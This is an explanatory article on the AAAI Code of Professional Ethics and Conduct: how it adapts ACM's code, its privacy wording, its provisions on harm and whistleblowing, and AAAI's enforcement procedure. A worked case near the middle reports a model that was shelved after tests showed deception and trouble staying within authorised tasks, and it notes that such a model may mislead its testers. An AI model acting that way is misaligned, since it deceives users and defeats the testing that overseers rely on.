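# AAAI's Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct

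## How AAAI adopted the code and what it changed in ACM's text

The AAAI Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct (the AAAI Code) is a set of ethical principles for people who work with artificial intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted it on 28 January 2019. AAAI was founded in 1979. It promotes AI research and the responsible use of AI, runs conferences, and publishes a magazine. It had about 4,000 members around the time of the code, according to Fox News' *Think AI is too scary*. Most of the code's wording comes from the more general Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the ACM Code) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals.

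A professional code is a society's published statement of what its members owe the public, their clients and employers, and each other. It isn't law, but people who join the society agree to follow it, and the society can discipline those who don't. Cherri Pancake, ACM's president in 2018, called the ACM Code "a contract among ourselves as professionals" in the booklet that ACM (2018) published with it. In the same booklet, Don Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf, who led ACM's ethics committee, described a more practical use for the code, which is to help professionals notice people whom the technical requirements leave out. Their example is a reading app that enlarges type for people with poor sight. The app can meet its specification and still fail those users if the instructions for enlarging the type are in a tiny font.

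### ACM's rewrite

In its previous code, from 1992, ACM had replaced rules tied to particular technologies with broad principles and turned from monitoring members towards educating them. By the mid-2010s the code was becoming outdated. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE), which maintains the code and handles complaints under it, was getting many questions about artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics, according to Communications of the ACM's *Making a Positive Impact*. The ACM Council, the society's governing body, told COPE to update the code. COPE set up an international task force under Gotterbarn and planned several rounds of drafting and public comment. It published the first draft in the society's magazine and expected to publish two more at six-month intervals.

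That first draft added two clauses. One made the public good "a central concern" in all professional work, so that a professional whose principles conflict would know which interest comes first. The other covered systems that become part of society's infrastructure. The final text kept both but changed "a central concern" to "the central concern". That change was one result of a longer argument over what "public good" and "harm" should mean.

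A less obvious change made the text easier to borrow. ACM replaced the words that introduce the principles, "As an ACM member I will" in the first draft, with "A computing professional should" in the final version. This turned a pledge by ACM's own members into a standard for a whole occupation, and another society could adopt most of the text by changing one word.

The ACM Council adopted the new code on 22 June 2018. ACM planned to announce it on 17 July, according to *AI Matters*, the blog of ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

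### AAAI's adaptation

AAAI's Executive Council, which AAAI members elect to govern the organization, adopted a modified version of ACM's code on 28 January 2019, seven months after ACM's vote. That was also the second day of a conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI and ACM held jointly in Honolulu. AAAI had earlier considered the consequences of its field in a 2008–09 presidential panel on long-term AI futures.

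AAAI also approved its *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019) (the events code) on the same day, which covers behaviour at the society's meetings and in online discussions about them. The two codes are easy to mix up because both have "conduct" in the title and AAAI gives the same email address for questions about either.

It is unclear who adapted ACM's text. In its history of the code, AAAI credits the same 25 people ACM had credited and none of its own. The copied credits repeat ACM's misspelling "Kate Varansky" for a task force member whose name is spelled Vazansky elsewhere in ACM's booklet. ACM lets anyone republish its code freely as long as they change nothing. AAAI did change it, so it presumably had ACM's agreement, though its history of the code does not mention one.

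In the December 2018 issue of AAAI's quarterly, *AI Magazine*, the society's news column, *AAAI News* (2018), included a warning that "the Code of Conduct, as drafted" had wide implications for specialised areas of law such as privacy and intellectual property. The speaker added that a specialist in nonprofit organisations should probably review the draft. The column's abstract does not identify the speaker or make clear which of the two codes was meant.

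The name fits the events code better, since AAAI (2019) called that document simply "the AAAI Code of Conduct" when publicising it in its winter news column. But the subject matter suggests the professional code. Rules about courtesy at conferences have little to do with intellectual property, whereas a draft built on ACM's text would have contained principles on copyrights and patents (1.5), privacy (1.6), and trade secrets and other confidential information (1.7). The professional code is therefore more likely, though this is only an inference from content. It could be checked against the full December column first, and then against the 2019 news columns, which dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 40* lists on pages 83–95 of the spring issue, 75–83 of the summer issue and 85–99 of the fall issue.

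### The structure of the code

Both codes have a preamble and 25 numbered principles in four sections. Section 1 has seven general ethical principles, such as 1.2, "Avoid harm". Section 2 has nine professional responsibilities. Section 3 has seven principles aimed mainly at leaders, including anyone with influence, teaching duties or managerial duties in a group. Section 4 has two principles on compliance. Each principle is followed by guidelines, which explain it in a few paragraphs. The preamble describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions and explicitly says it is not an algorithm for making them. When several principles bear on a case, the public good comes first, meaning the interest of everyone whom computing affects.

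### What AAAI kept

AAAI's code is nearly the same as ACM's. AAAI replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional" throughout. Apart from that substitution and a few hyphens, the guidelines under 23 of the 25 principles match ACM's word for word. The exceptions are 1.6, on privacy, and 4.2, on violations, which AAAI rewrote to refer to its own Executive Council and bylaws.

AAAI edited ACM's text lightly and left some references to computing unchanged. All people are still "stakeholders in computing" in Principle 1.1, and Principle 3.1 still concerns "all professional computing work". This makes no practical difference, because AI work is computing work and both principles therefore cover it.

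AAAI added surprisingly little about AI itself. Under 2.5, the only passage that names the technology, professionals should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it often or not deploy it. ACM wrote that passage, as well as the advice in 1.2 to analyse the "emergent properties of systems". AAAI wrote no new principle or guideline specific to AI, such as one on training data or autonomous systems. It also left out the case studies that ACM publishes with its own code. The AAAI Code is therefore weak evidence of what obligations AI researchers as a group thought their work carried in 2019. It is better evidence that their society considered ACM's general guidance good enough. ACM's committee did have many questions about AI to consider when it began its revision, so that guidance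 took AI into account.

The preamble contains AAAI's own additions. AAAI acknowledges its debt to ACM there and presents the code as "a standard of ethical and professional conduct for all AAAI members", one that the society can hold them to. The code also offers guidance to every AI professional, whether or not they belong to AAAI, including practitioners, teachers, students, "influencers" and anyone who uses AI technology "in an impactful way". Neither AAAI nor ACM defines "impactful". On a plain reading, it covers a radiologist who relies on a model to sort scans, and probably the hospital manager who bought the model.

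### What AAAI changed: privacy

The main change of substance is in the second and third paragraphs of the guidelines to 1.6.

| Point | ACM Code | AAAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| When a professional may use personal information | Only for "legitimate ends", and not where the use would violate the rights of a person or group | "in accordance with the applicable laws and regulations" |
| Precautions against leaks, errors and re-identification | Part of the duty above: "This requires taking precautions" | A duty of their own: professionals "should take precautions" |
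| What people should be able to find out | What data an organisation collects about them and how it uses the data | The same, and also "where it is transmitted for processing" |
| How much to collect | "Only the minimum amount of personal information necessary" | "Only the necessary personal information" |

The most important change is in the first row, where AAAI replaced ACM's moral test for the use of personal information with a legal one. The two tests give different results when the law allows a use that violates people's rights.

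Suppose a company in a country where no law restricts monitoring at work asks an AI professional to build a model that reads employees' messages and estimates how likely each person is to join a union, so that managers can prevent an organising drive. The company announces the programme, explains where it sends the messages, and makes a signed consent form a condition of the job. Under ACM's wording, 1.6 gives the professional a clear reason to refuse, because the purpose is hard to call legitimate and the project intrudes on the employees' freedom of association. Under AAAI's wording, the project passes the opening test of 1.6 because it breaks no law. The announcement and the consent form go some way towards meeting the rest, although it is fair to doubt that consent means much when anyone who refuses loses the job.

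Other parts of the AAAI Code still give grounds for objecting to the project. Principle 1.1 includes a duty to promote fundamental human rights, and Principle 1.4 lists union membership among the forbidden grounds of discrimination. Under Principle 2.3, professionals should challenge unethical rules, so AAAI plainly does not think that everything lawful is acceptable. But the professional loses the provision written for this case. An objector has to argue from a very general duty about human rights, or wait until the company treats somebody worse because of a score.

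The legal test that AAAI put in 1.6 adds little, because both codes already oblige professionals, in 2.3, to obey the law unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking it. Someone handling personal data under the ACM Code therefore faces two tests, the law in 2.3 and people's rights in 1.6. AAAI replaced the rights test with a second legal test, which is stricter than the one in 2.3 because it has no exception for unethical laws. A professional who used personal data unlawfully to expose a serious danger might find support in 2.3 but none in 1.6, and would have to consider the public good to decide between them.

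There is still a decent case for AAAI's wording. "Legitimate ends" is vague, and members who could lose their membership over a breach can fairly expect to know in advance what counts as one. Statutes are usually more definite, but they vary from country to country, so the same model can comply with 1.6 in one place and breach it in another.

The other changes are smaller, and not all of them strengthen the text. AAAI made the precautions a separate duty, so they apply even where no law requires them. Telling people where their data goes is also an improvement, especially under a legal test, because the place of processing can determine which country's law protects them. Dropping "minimum amount" loosens the text slightly. "Necessary" may already mean the minimum, but a developer can nearly always claim that more data would improve a model, and ACM's phrase gives developers a stronger reason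 to consider how little would be enough.

We can only guess why AAAI made these changes. They did not come from ACM's first public draft, which already contained "legitimate ends" and "minimum amount" when Communications of the ACM printed it. Given the warning of December 2018, a lawyer who reviewed the draft might well have replaced an open-ended promise about rights with a promise to obey the law. This is a weak inference, because the abstract does not establish that the warning concerned this code or that anyone carried out the review. The warning also covered intellectual property, yet AAAI changed only the name of the professional in principle 1.5, which deals with that subject.

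AAAI does not appear to have revised the code since 2019. In June 2026 its page still listed 28 January 2019 as the adoption date and showed no amendments. The wording from the preamble to the end of section 3, including the altered privacy guidelines, was the same in April 2024 as in June 2026. AAAI could have edited the code before April 2024 without announcing it, but its own history of the code contains no sign of this.

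## Applying the provisions on harm, responsibility and the public good

AAAI copied nearly all of its guidelines from ACM, so ACM's drafts, commentary and case studies are the best evidence of what those guidelines mean in practice.

### Whose interests count

Under Principle 3.1, the public good should be the central concern in all professional work. AI professionals should consider it explicitly at every stage of a project, from research and design to retirement and disposal. The principle is in the section for leaders, but it applies to everyone.

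ACM settled the rank of the public good between its second and third drafts. The preamble to the second draft called it "a primary consideration" in one place and "the paramount consideration" in another, so it was unclear whether a client's deadline or an employer's profit could rank beside it. ACM changed the first phrase to "the primary consideration" and made the matching change in 3.1. It also put a duty to support the public good at the start of the preamble. A note in ACM's annotated comparison of the two drafts explains that this position marks the duty as "the highest principle and main purpose of the Code". ACM left no note on the change from "a" to "the", but presumably made it for the same reason.

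Some commenters on the drafts thought "the public good" was too vague to mean anything and pointed out that societies differ in important ways. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, the Communications of the ACM article that introduced the third draft, the task force agreed that the term was broad but thought it more practical than naming a few societies, trying to list all the relevant ones, or dropping the idea. Counting everyone is a decent answer to the question of whose good matters, but it doesn't help much when one group's good conflicts with another's.

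Principle 1.1 provides a partial rule for conflicts between groups, which is that the needs of "those less advantaged" should get more attention and priority. Suppose an update makes a speech recogniser slightly more accurate for most customers but much worse for people with speech impairments. Under 1.1, the team should give extra weight to the second group's loss but need not treat it as decisive. It could reasonably release the update and keep the old model available to those who need it.

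### What counts as harm

Principle 1.2 defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". The examples include physical and mental injury, lost or leaked information, and damage to someone's property or reputation or to the environment. The word "unjustified" qualifies each example but is not in the definition, so a justified negative consequence is still harm, and the people responsible still have to minimise it.

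The drafters did not explain "unjustified", which was already in the second draft, but their later comments show why they needed a qualification like it. Respondents had objected that a duty to avoid harm was inconsistent with work for the military or the police, where some systems exist partly to cause harm. The task force responded by adding a sentence that requires those responsible to ensure that harm is ethically justified when it is an intentional part of a system. According to a note in ACM's comparison, the sentence makes clear that the code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

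This exception is narrower than it looks, because the final text requires the makers of such a system to minimise all the harm it causes, whereas the third draft required them to minimise only the unintended harm. ACM's booklet includes a classroom exercise on the point, in which Pat is writing guidance software for a bomb meant to destroy missile sites and decides that accuracy hardly matters because the blast destroys an area 1,000 metres across. Students have to find what Pat has missed, and one answer is the duty to minimise harm, since a bomb that lands off target may kill people for no military gain.

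In another case in the booklet, ACM thought intended harm was justified. A fictional web host, Rogue Services, refuses to remove customers who spread malware, and its country's laws are too weak to force it. Security companies and government organisations write a worm to destroy the malicious services. ACM found this consistent with the code because the targets were clearly harmful and other approaches had failed, although it wanted more precautions to protect Rogue's honest customers. In the real 2008 incident behind the case, the company that connected a host called McColo to the internet cut it off instead, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether Rogue's attackers had tried everything.

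Most harm from AI is unintended. For such harm, the code requires professionals to consider the effects on everyone beforehand, follow accepted best practices unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to, and undo or mitigate any harm that results. After some respondents objected that almost every system does some harm, the task force distinguished intended from unintended harm more clearly and added the duty to minimise the unintended kind. Flick and Miller, two of its members, also defended the concept of harm against a critical letter, arguing that people understand ideas such as harm and dignity and that professionals can apply them in technical decisions.

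The guidelines are right about clear cases of intended and unintended harm, but some common cases fall between the two. A team that releases a model knowing that it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice does not intend the harm but can foresee it. The guidelines require the team to mitigate that harm. They do not expressly require the team to justify the risk first, as they would if the harm were intended.

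### Whether to build or release a system

Under Principle 2.5, the makers of an unpredictable system should either keep reassessing its risks or not deploy it. ACM's drafts called for extraordinary care over "self-changing systems". The final text refers instead to "machine learning systems", which also include models that stay fixed after training. Neither ACM nor AAAI explained when reassessment is enough and when a team should hold a system back. Under the wording of 2.5 alone, developers may release an unpredictable model, however severe the possible harm, as long as they keep reassessing its risks.

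Under Principle 2.9, on security, "the best option may be to not implement the system" when misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable". The wording is oddly weaker for harm that a team can foresee than for harm that it can't. Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting, was much blunter in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). His answer for a professional wondering whether to facilitate something bad for society was "No, I should not", which is hard to find stated so directly in the code.

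Individual engineers have a stronger basis for decisions about their own work. Under Principle 2.6, a professional's ethical judgement should be the final guide in deciding whether to take an assignment. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* that management should decide whether to build a product at all, and that engineers mainly influence how to build it. They accept that an engineer who thinks management has overlooked a major ethical issue has a duty to check. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer can decline a project without having the power to stop it.

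The duties continue after release. Under Principle 3.7, leaders whose systems become part of society's infrastructure should monitor how much people depend on them, set policies for fair access, and expect their obligations to change as adoption grows. If no proper standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops one. In the second draft, there only "may be" such a duty.

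One case in ACM's booklet involves all three principles. Blocker Plus, a fictional web filter for schools and libraries, uses machine learning and keeps learning from user feedback. It starts to block pages about gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination and climate change, apparently because activist groups have fed it misleading reports. ACM says that machine learning called for extraordinary care under 2.5, and that under 2.9 the developers should have protected the filter better against deliberate misuse. It adds that under 3.7 they must now correct the filter because it has become part of schools' infrastructure.

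### When principles collide

An AI professional who sees signs of a risk that might cause harm has a duty under 1.2 to report it. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Careless reports can also do harm, so the professional should assess the situation first. ACM widened this duty during drafting. The second draft covered only risks of "serious personal or social harm" that a professional encountered at work, and the third dropped both limits. ACM also changed 2.5 in the final text, from "should be reported" to "must be reported", for issues that might result in major risk.

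That "must" is one of only five in the AAAI Code. The task force explained in Communications of the ACM that it preferred "should" because principles can conflict. If professionals "must" follow two principles but can follow only one, they break the code whatever they do. With "should", they can set one principle aside and explain why.

Confidentiality is the most likely obstacle to whistleblowing. Under Principle 1.7, professionals should protect trade secrets, research data and other confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's regulations or the code. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". The third draft had a wider exception, which applied whenever another principle of the code required disclosure, so the duty to report in 1.2 could override confidentiality directly. The final text requires evidence of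 a violation, and a dangerous system might not involve one. The exception could still cover evidence that a manager ignored a serious risk, since doing so arguably violates 1.2. But this argument works only against individuals. *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (Wolf and Flick, 2024) points out that ACM's code does not apply to companies.

Principle 2.3 creates a similar conflict over rules. It allows professionals to break laws and employers' policies when there is a compelling ethical justification, but they should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels first. A rule may be unethical if it has an inadequate moral basis or "causes recognizable harm". The second test is very easy to meet, since most rules harm someone. ACM's third draft counted only harm that breaking the rule could mitigate, which seems the better test.

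The preamble prescribes thoughtful judgement for all such conflicts, with the public good paramount. This settles easy cases, since an employer's embarrassment does not outweigh a danger to the public. But it leaves open how strong the evidence has to be, how long to wait for managers to act, and whether a journalist can ever count as an appropriate authority. Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes of this kind are too vague to guide engineers and encourage them to pick whichever principle suits them. The conflict between 1.2 and 1.7 supports their argument, because engineers can cite the code to justify either leaking or keeping quiet.

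### What the law protects

Under 2.3, someone who breaks a rule for ethical reasons must accept responsibility for doing so. Neither AAAI nor ACM can stop an employer from firing that person, but the law sometimes can. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers of the most compute-intensive AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbids developers from retaliating against them for reporting dangers or silencing them by contract.

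This protection covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

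SB 53 is much narrower than the duty in 1.2. These provisions would not help an engineer worried about a biased hiring model, or one who went to a newspaper. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to the government or to their superiors. In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of that Act. Both laws concern legal violations, so a lawful but dangerous project can fall outside them.

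### A worked case: GPT-6.1 Astra

ACM's method for applying its code has four steps: Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate (CARE). ACM's booklet uses it mostly to judge past decisions. *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil* (Gotterbarn and Wolf, 2020) adapts the method for making decisions, allowing a team to return to earlier steps before committing to a decision.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This reference applies CARE to a hypothetical engineer on the testing team who has these results before anyone has decided whether to release the model.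 The analysis is this reference's own and does not describe OpenAI's deliberations.

The engineer would first consider whom the decision affects. Users might give the model access to their email or files, and the people they deal with would bear some of the risk without choosing to. Other users would go without a useful product if OpenAI delayed. The engineer would also want to know how often the model deceived people, how serious the cases were, and whether they occurred in situations that resemble ordinary use.

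Nobody designed the model to deceive, so any harm would be unintended under Principle 1.2, but after the tests it would no longer be unforeseen. Principle 2.5 matters most here. It allows the release of an unpredictable system if its makers keep reassessing it, but this safeguard only works if the tests are informative. A model that deceives people may also mislead its testers, so passing a later test would be weaker evidence of safety than usual. This favours the other option in 2.5, not deploying the model. If the results might lead to major risk, the engineer must also report them to the appropriate parties, and under Principle 1.3 the engineer should fully disclose the model's limitations.

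In the review step, the engineer considers which actions are available and who has authority to take them. OpenAI could release the model on schedule, offer it to a few customers without access to sensitive accounts, retrain it, or abandon it. The engineer probably can't choose among these but can put the results in writing, recommend against release, and refuse to describe the model as safe. Gotterbarn and Wolf warn against assuming the only options are to resign quietly, do the wrong thing, or lead a public outcry. They suggest showing the company why it would benefit from refusing, for example by asking whether someone might sue.

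The best option on these facts is to recommend withholding the model until it meets a standard the team set in advance. The drawback is that users wait for a product that might have served most of them well. OpenAI's decision is therefore consistent with the code, but a small, closely monitored release might have been too. None of the code's principles sets a threshold for acceptable deception, and OpenAI reportedly based its decision on its own standard.

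If managers had insisted on a full release, the engineer should have challenged them internally first. If the results pointed to a catastrophic risk, the natural next step would have been to report it to the attorney general, and SB 53 would probably have protected someone with this job. If the danger was less serious, the engineer might still have had a duty to report it under 1.2, but without protection under SB 53.

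### Whether reading a code changes decisions

All this assumes that professionals who read a code act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it rested on the ACM Code. The ACM Code group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Students in that group saw the code's second draft because the final version was not yet available.

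Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted online about subjects such as reporting problems, collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students. For each scenario, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could download data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers then compared the two groups' answers.

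Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 said they would build the test-evading software, compared with 21 of 56 in the control group. Awareness of the real scandal was more clearly associated with people's answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned it said they would build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind.

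The null result does not rule out a moderate effect, because the groups were small. In one vignette on intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first action, against 50% of those without it, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people said they would do, with only two actions to choose from. The paper cites six studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

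The finding probably applies to the AAAI Code too, since the texts are so similar. ACM's drafters do not appear to have published a reply, and nobody appears to have replicated the experiment. But Gotterbarn and Wolf later recommended that teams identify the relevant principles for each project, write them into its requirements, and get regular reminders instead of a 15-minute training session once a year. McNamara and colleagues did not test this more demanding practice, which has a better chance of working than showing people a code once before a questionnaire.

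## Reporting a breach and what AAAI can do about it

AAAI can discipline members who break the code and expel them in serious cases. The whole procedure consists of two principles in the code and one paragraph of the society's bylaws.

### Raising a concern and reporting it

Under Principle 4.1, anyone the code addresses who notices a breach should try to resolve the problem and, "when reasonable", raise it with the person who seems responsible. AAAI does not explain when this would be unreasonable, but it clearly would be if that person is a supervisor who could fire the one complaining, a colleague who might destroy evidence, or a harasser. Otherwise, talking to the person first is usually worthwhile, because the apparent breach may be a misunderstanding, and the person can often fix a real one faster than a committee could.

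Under Principle 4.2, AAAI members who recognise a breach "should consider reporting" it to the society. This is weaker than the duty in 1.2 to report signs of a dangerous system, since a member who considers reporting a breach and decides against it has still complied with 4.2. AAAI does not specify whether non-members can report a breach, though 4.2 does not prohibit it. The code's page has an email address for inquiries but no complaint form.

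A report should identify the principles at issue, what happened and when, and the evidence. Some principles are much better grounds for a complaint than others. Principle 1.3 expressly classes deliberately false claims, fabricated data and bribes as violations, and Principle 1.4 does the same for prejudicial discrimination. Most of the other principles describe what professionals "should" do and leave room for judgement. It is therefore far easier to prove that a member invented experimental results than that the member gave too little weight to the public good.

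Principle 1.7 lets a professional disclose confidential evidence of a breach to "appropriate authorities", and AAAI is presumably one of these for breaches of its own code. An employer may disagree, and could still fire or sue the person who disclosed it. California's SB 53 might not help either, because it does not list professional societies among the bodies employees can report to. It would be safer to talk to a lawyer before sending AAAI an employer's documents.

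### Review, hearing and vote

The Executive Council, or a committee it appoints, "may" review a report, but 4.2 does not require AAAI to review it, reply to it, or explain a decision to drop it. If the reviewers find a violation, the Council can choose suspension, expulsion, or a penalty that 4.2 does not name.

For suspension and expulsion, 4.2 refers to Article VI, Section 6 of the bylaws, which requires AAAI to first give the member written notice with reasons, and then a hearing with a timely chance to respond. Either penalty requires the votes of two-thirds of "all the members of the Council", so a committee can investigate and recommend but can't expel anyone.

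The Council also needs "cause", which the bylaws do not define. AAAI's bylaws have no article on the code, whereas the *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* include the preamble and all 25 principles of the ACM Code. AAAI's Council must therefore decide whether the member broke the code and whether the breach is serious enough to count as cause. Under principle 4.2, violations are inconsistent with membership, which suggests that any breach could qualify. But it would be absurd to expel someone for falling behind on technical reading, even though keeping skills up to date is part of principle 2.2.

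The number of votes needed depends on who counts as a member of the Council under the bylaws. Four officers (the president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer) and 12 elected councillors make 16 voting members, assuming AAAI has not created any further offices. The chairs of six committees also sit on the Council, without a vote unless they already have one in another role. The past president chairs two of those committees, so the chairs add at most four people, for a total of at most 20 members.

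Expulsion therefore takes 11 votes if only voting members count, and as many as 14 if the non-voting chairs count too. Read literally, the bylaws support the higher number because they define the Council as including the chairs, though it is odd to count people who can't vote towards a voting threshold. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so three absences could prevent expulsion if the chairs count, while it would take six if they don't. A member facing expulsion should ask AAAI before the hearing how it will count.

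Reinstating a member takes fewer votes than expelling one. Under Section 8, an expelled member can apply in writing for reinstatement, which requires only a majority vote. For ordinary decisions, the bylaws require a majority of councillors to be present and a majority of those present to agree. If the Council has 16 councillors for this purpose, nine could meet and five of them could readmit someone whom 11 had expelled. The bylaws set no special threshold for a warning or another mild penalty, so an ordinary majority would presumably be enough for those too.

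Members can also resign before a hearing. Neither the code nor the bylaws explain whether AAAI could then continue the case or record a finding.

### What ACM's procedure adds

ACM has a separate and much longer enforcement policy. In the version in force in August 2022, complaints go to the chair of COPE, who can dismiss those that contain too few facts or seem to be in bad faith. For the rest, ACM can offer the accused person a remedy straight away or open a preliminary inquiry. Investigators can interview both sides, collect documents and consult experts, and ACM tries to finish within six months. If the chair finds a breach and the accused person rejects the proposed penalty, the case goes to a hearing before the full ACM Council or, if both sides agree, three Council members chosen at random.

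| Point | AAAI Code and bylaws | ACM's policy in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for complaints | None stated | Normally 180 days after the alleged breach |
| Standard of proof | None stated | "More likely than not" |
| Penalties | Suspension, expulsion and unnamed others | Eight examples, including a letter of admonishment, counselling, a publishing ban and expulsion |
| Vote | Two-thirds of all Council members to suspend or expel | Three-fourths of all Council members, or two of the three panellists |
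| Appeal | None stated, though an expelled member can seek reinstatement | Within 30 days, to ACM's president |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule for complaints | Anyone with a conflict must step aside |
| Retaliation against people who report | No specific rule | Forbidden, and itself grounds for a complaint |
| Confidentiality | None stated | Expected of everyone involved |

ACM has since changed parts of this. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists an update to the enforcement policy, completed in March 2024, and describes subcommittees of COPE that investigate and decide complaints, so the hearing before the Council may no longer exist. An appeals committee, rather than the president, now hears appeals. The deadline is still 30 days, but the person appealing must provide new material or other substantive information that might change the decision.

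The most serious gaps in AAAI's procedure concern conflicts of interest and retaliation. Suppose a doctoral student reports a well-known professor for fabricating data. AAAI's members elect most of the Council from among themselves, so some councillors may have written papers with the professor or may depend on the professor's good opinion. No written AAAI rule requires those councillors to stand aside from the case, and AAAI doesn't specifically promise to act if the professor retaliates by writing the student a bad reference. For matters the bylaws don't cover, AAAI uses Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of meeting procedure. The manual may fill some of the gaps about hearings, but it is little help to a student who wants to know in advance whether reporting is safe.

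A short procedure partly suits a small society. ACM spends significant sums each year enforcing its policies, according to Communications of the ACM, and AAAI has far fewer members to pay for such work. But writing down a deadline, a standard of proof and a rule on conflicts of interest would cost very little. AAAI could adapt ACM's policy, as it did ACM's code.

Penalties short of expulsion also need someone to carry them out. SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human–computer interaction, said that ACM had struggled to enforce sanctions until it built a database of violations. People who appoint volunteers now check names against it. They learn whether a sanction makes someone ineligible, but not what the person did or how long the ban lasts. AAAI's code and bylaws do not provide for a similar check, so enforcing a ban from its conferences might depend on each year's organisers knowing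 about it.

### Whether AAAI has disciplined anyone

AAAI's page for the code has no figures on complaints, findings or penalties. This is weak evidence that the Council has never used its powers, because professional societies rarely disclose such cases. When ACM considered disclosing more about serious violations, a law firm that reviewed its draft policy warned of a "significant" risk of defamation claims.

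Judging by ACM's experience, AAAI would probably have few cases anyway. In early 2023 Communications of the ACM reported that ACM received 5–10 complaints under its code each year, of which 2–5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM has roughly 100,000 members and AAAI had about 4,000 around 2019. If AAAI's members complained at the same rate, the society would have received two or three complaints since it adopted the code, and about one would have been worth investigating. This estimate is crude, since AAAI's members are mostly researchers and may complain about different things, but it suggests that we should expect to hear of almost no cases whether or not the procedure works.

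Members' one way to find out more is to inspect AAAI's records, which the bylaws allow for "any proper purpose". The bylaws also require AAAI to keep minutes of Council meetings. AAAI might argue that curiosity about discipline isn't a proper purpose, or might withhold names. It would be better if AAAI published annual totals without identifying anyone, like those in ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* for complaints about publications.

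### People who are not members

AAAI can't expel someone who never joined. ACM has the same problem, and in June 2023 its ethics committee began to explore applying the ACM Code to non-members, according to Wolf. But AAAI can exclude non-members from its conferences and publications, which they value.

The events code binds sponsors and everyone who attends an AAAI event. It prohibits harassment, including bullying, stalking, unwelcome sexual attention and sustained disruption of talks. Ignoring such behaviour also counts as harassment, so a bystander could in theory break the events code. AAAI authorises its representatives to remove a violator temporarily or permanently, or to call the police. People can report a breach to a representative at the event, the executive director or any AAAI officer.

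A complaint under the events code is also more certain to be considered, because a subcommittee of the Executive Council "will" review it, whereas the Council only "may" review a report under the AAAI Code. If the accused is a member, the Council can then expel them under the same section of the bylaws. The events code is therefore the better route for reporting harassment at a conference, even though harassment also breaches Principle 1.4. It doesn't help with a dangerous product or a dishonest safety evaluation, because it covers how people behave at events and not the work they present there.

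AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024) covers some of that work. Authors must guarantee that their papers are original, credit the right people, and disclose funding, conflicts of interest and any errors they find after submission. Reviewers must report suspected serious misconduct. AAAI promises to immediately remove any manuscript or publication that falls short of these standards. Losing a paper may hurt a researcher more than losing a membership, and AAAI can remove papers by non-members too.

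The statement does not cite the AAAI Code, although both cover honesty and credit. It also has no procedure for people accused of breaking it. The June 2024 version had a passage on allegations of plagiarism, including plagiarism from using a large language model, but AAAI left it out of the July version.

### Ethics review of papers

The organisers of AAAI's 2021 conference, AAAI-21, went beyond plagiarism and authorship by asking all authors for a statement on the ethical benefits and harms that their research might have. They also asked reviewers to assess the ethics of papers and warned that they could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Programme co-chair Kevin Leyton-Brown described the results in UBC Computer Science's *AI expert examines value of ethical statements*.

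The conference received about 10,000 submissions and published around 1,700. Reviewers flagged very few for ethical concerns. Senior members of the programme committee looked at those papers first and passed some on to the chairs, who consulted the AAAI Ethics Committee in exceptional cases. With more than 10,000 volunteers, the checks were uneven, and Leyton-Brown acknowledged that some reviewers probably ignored the policy.

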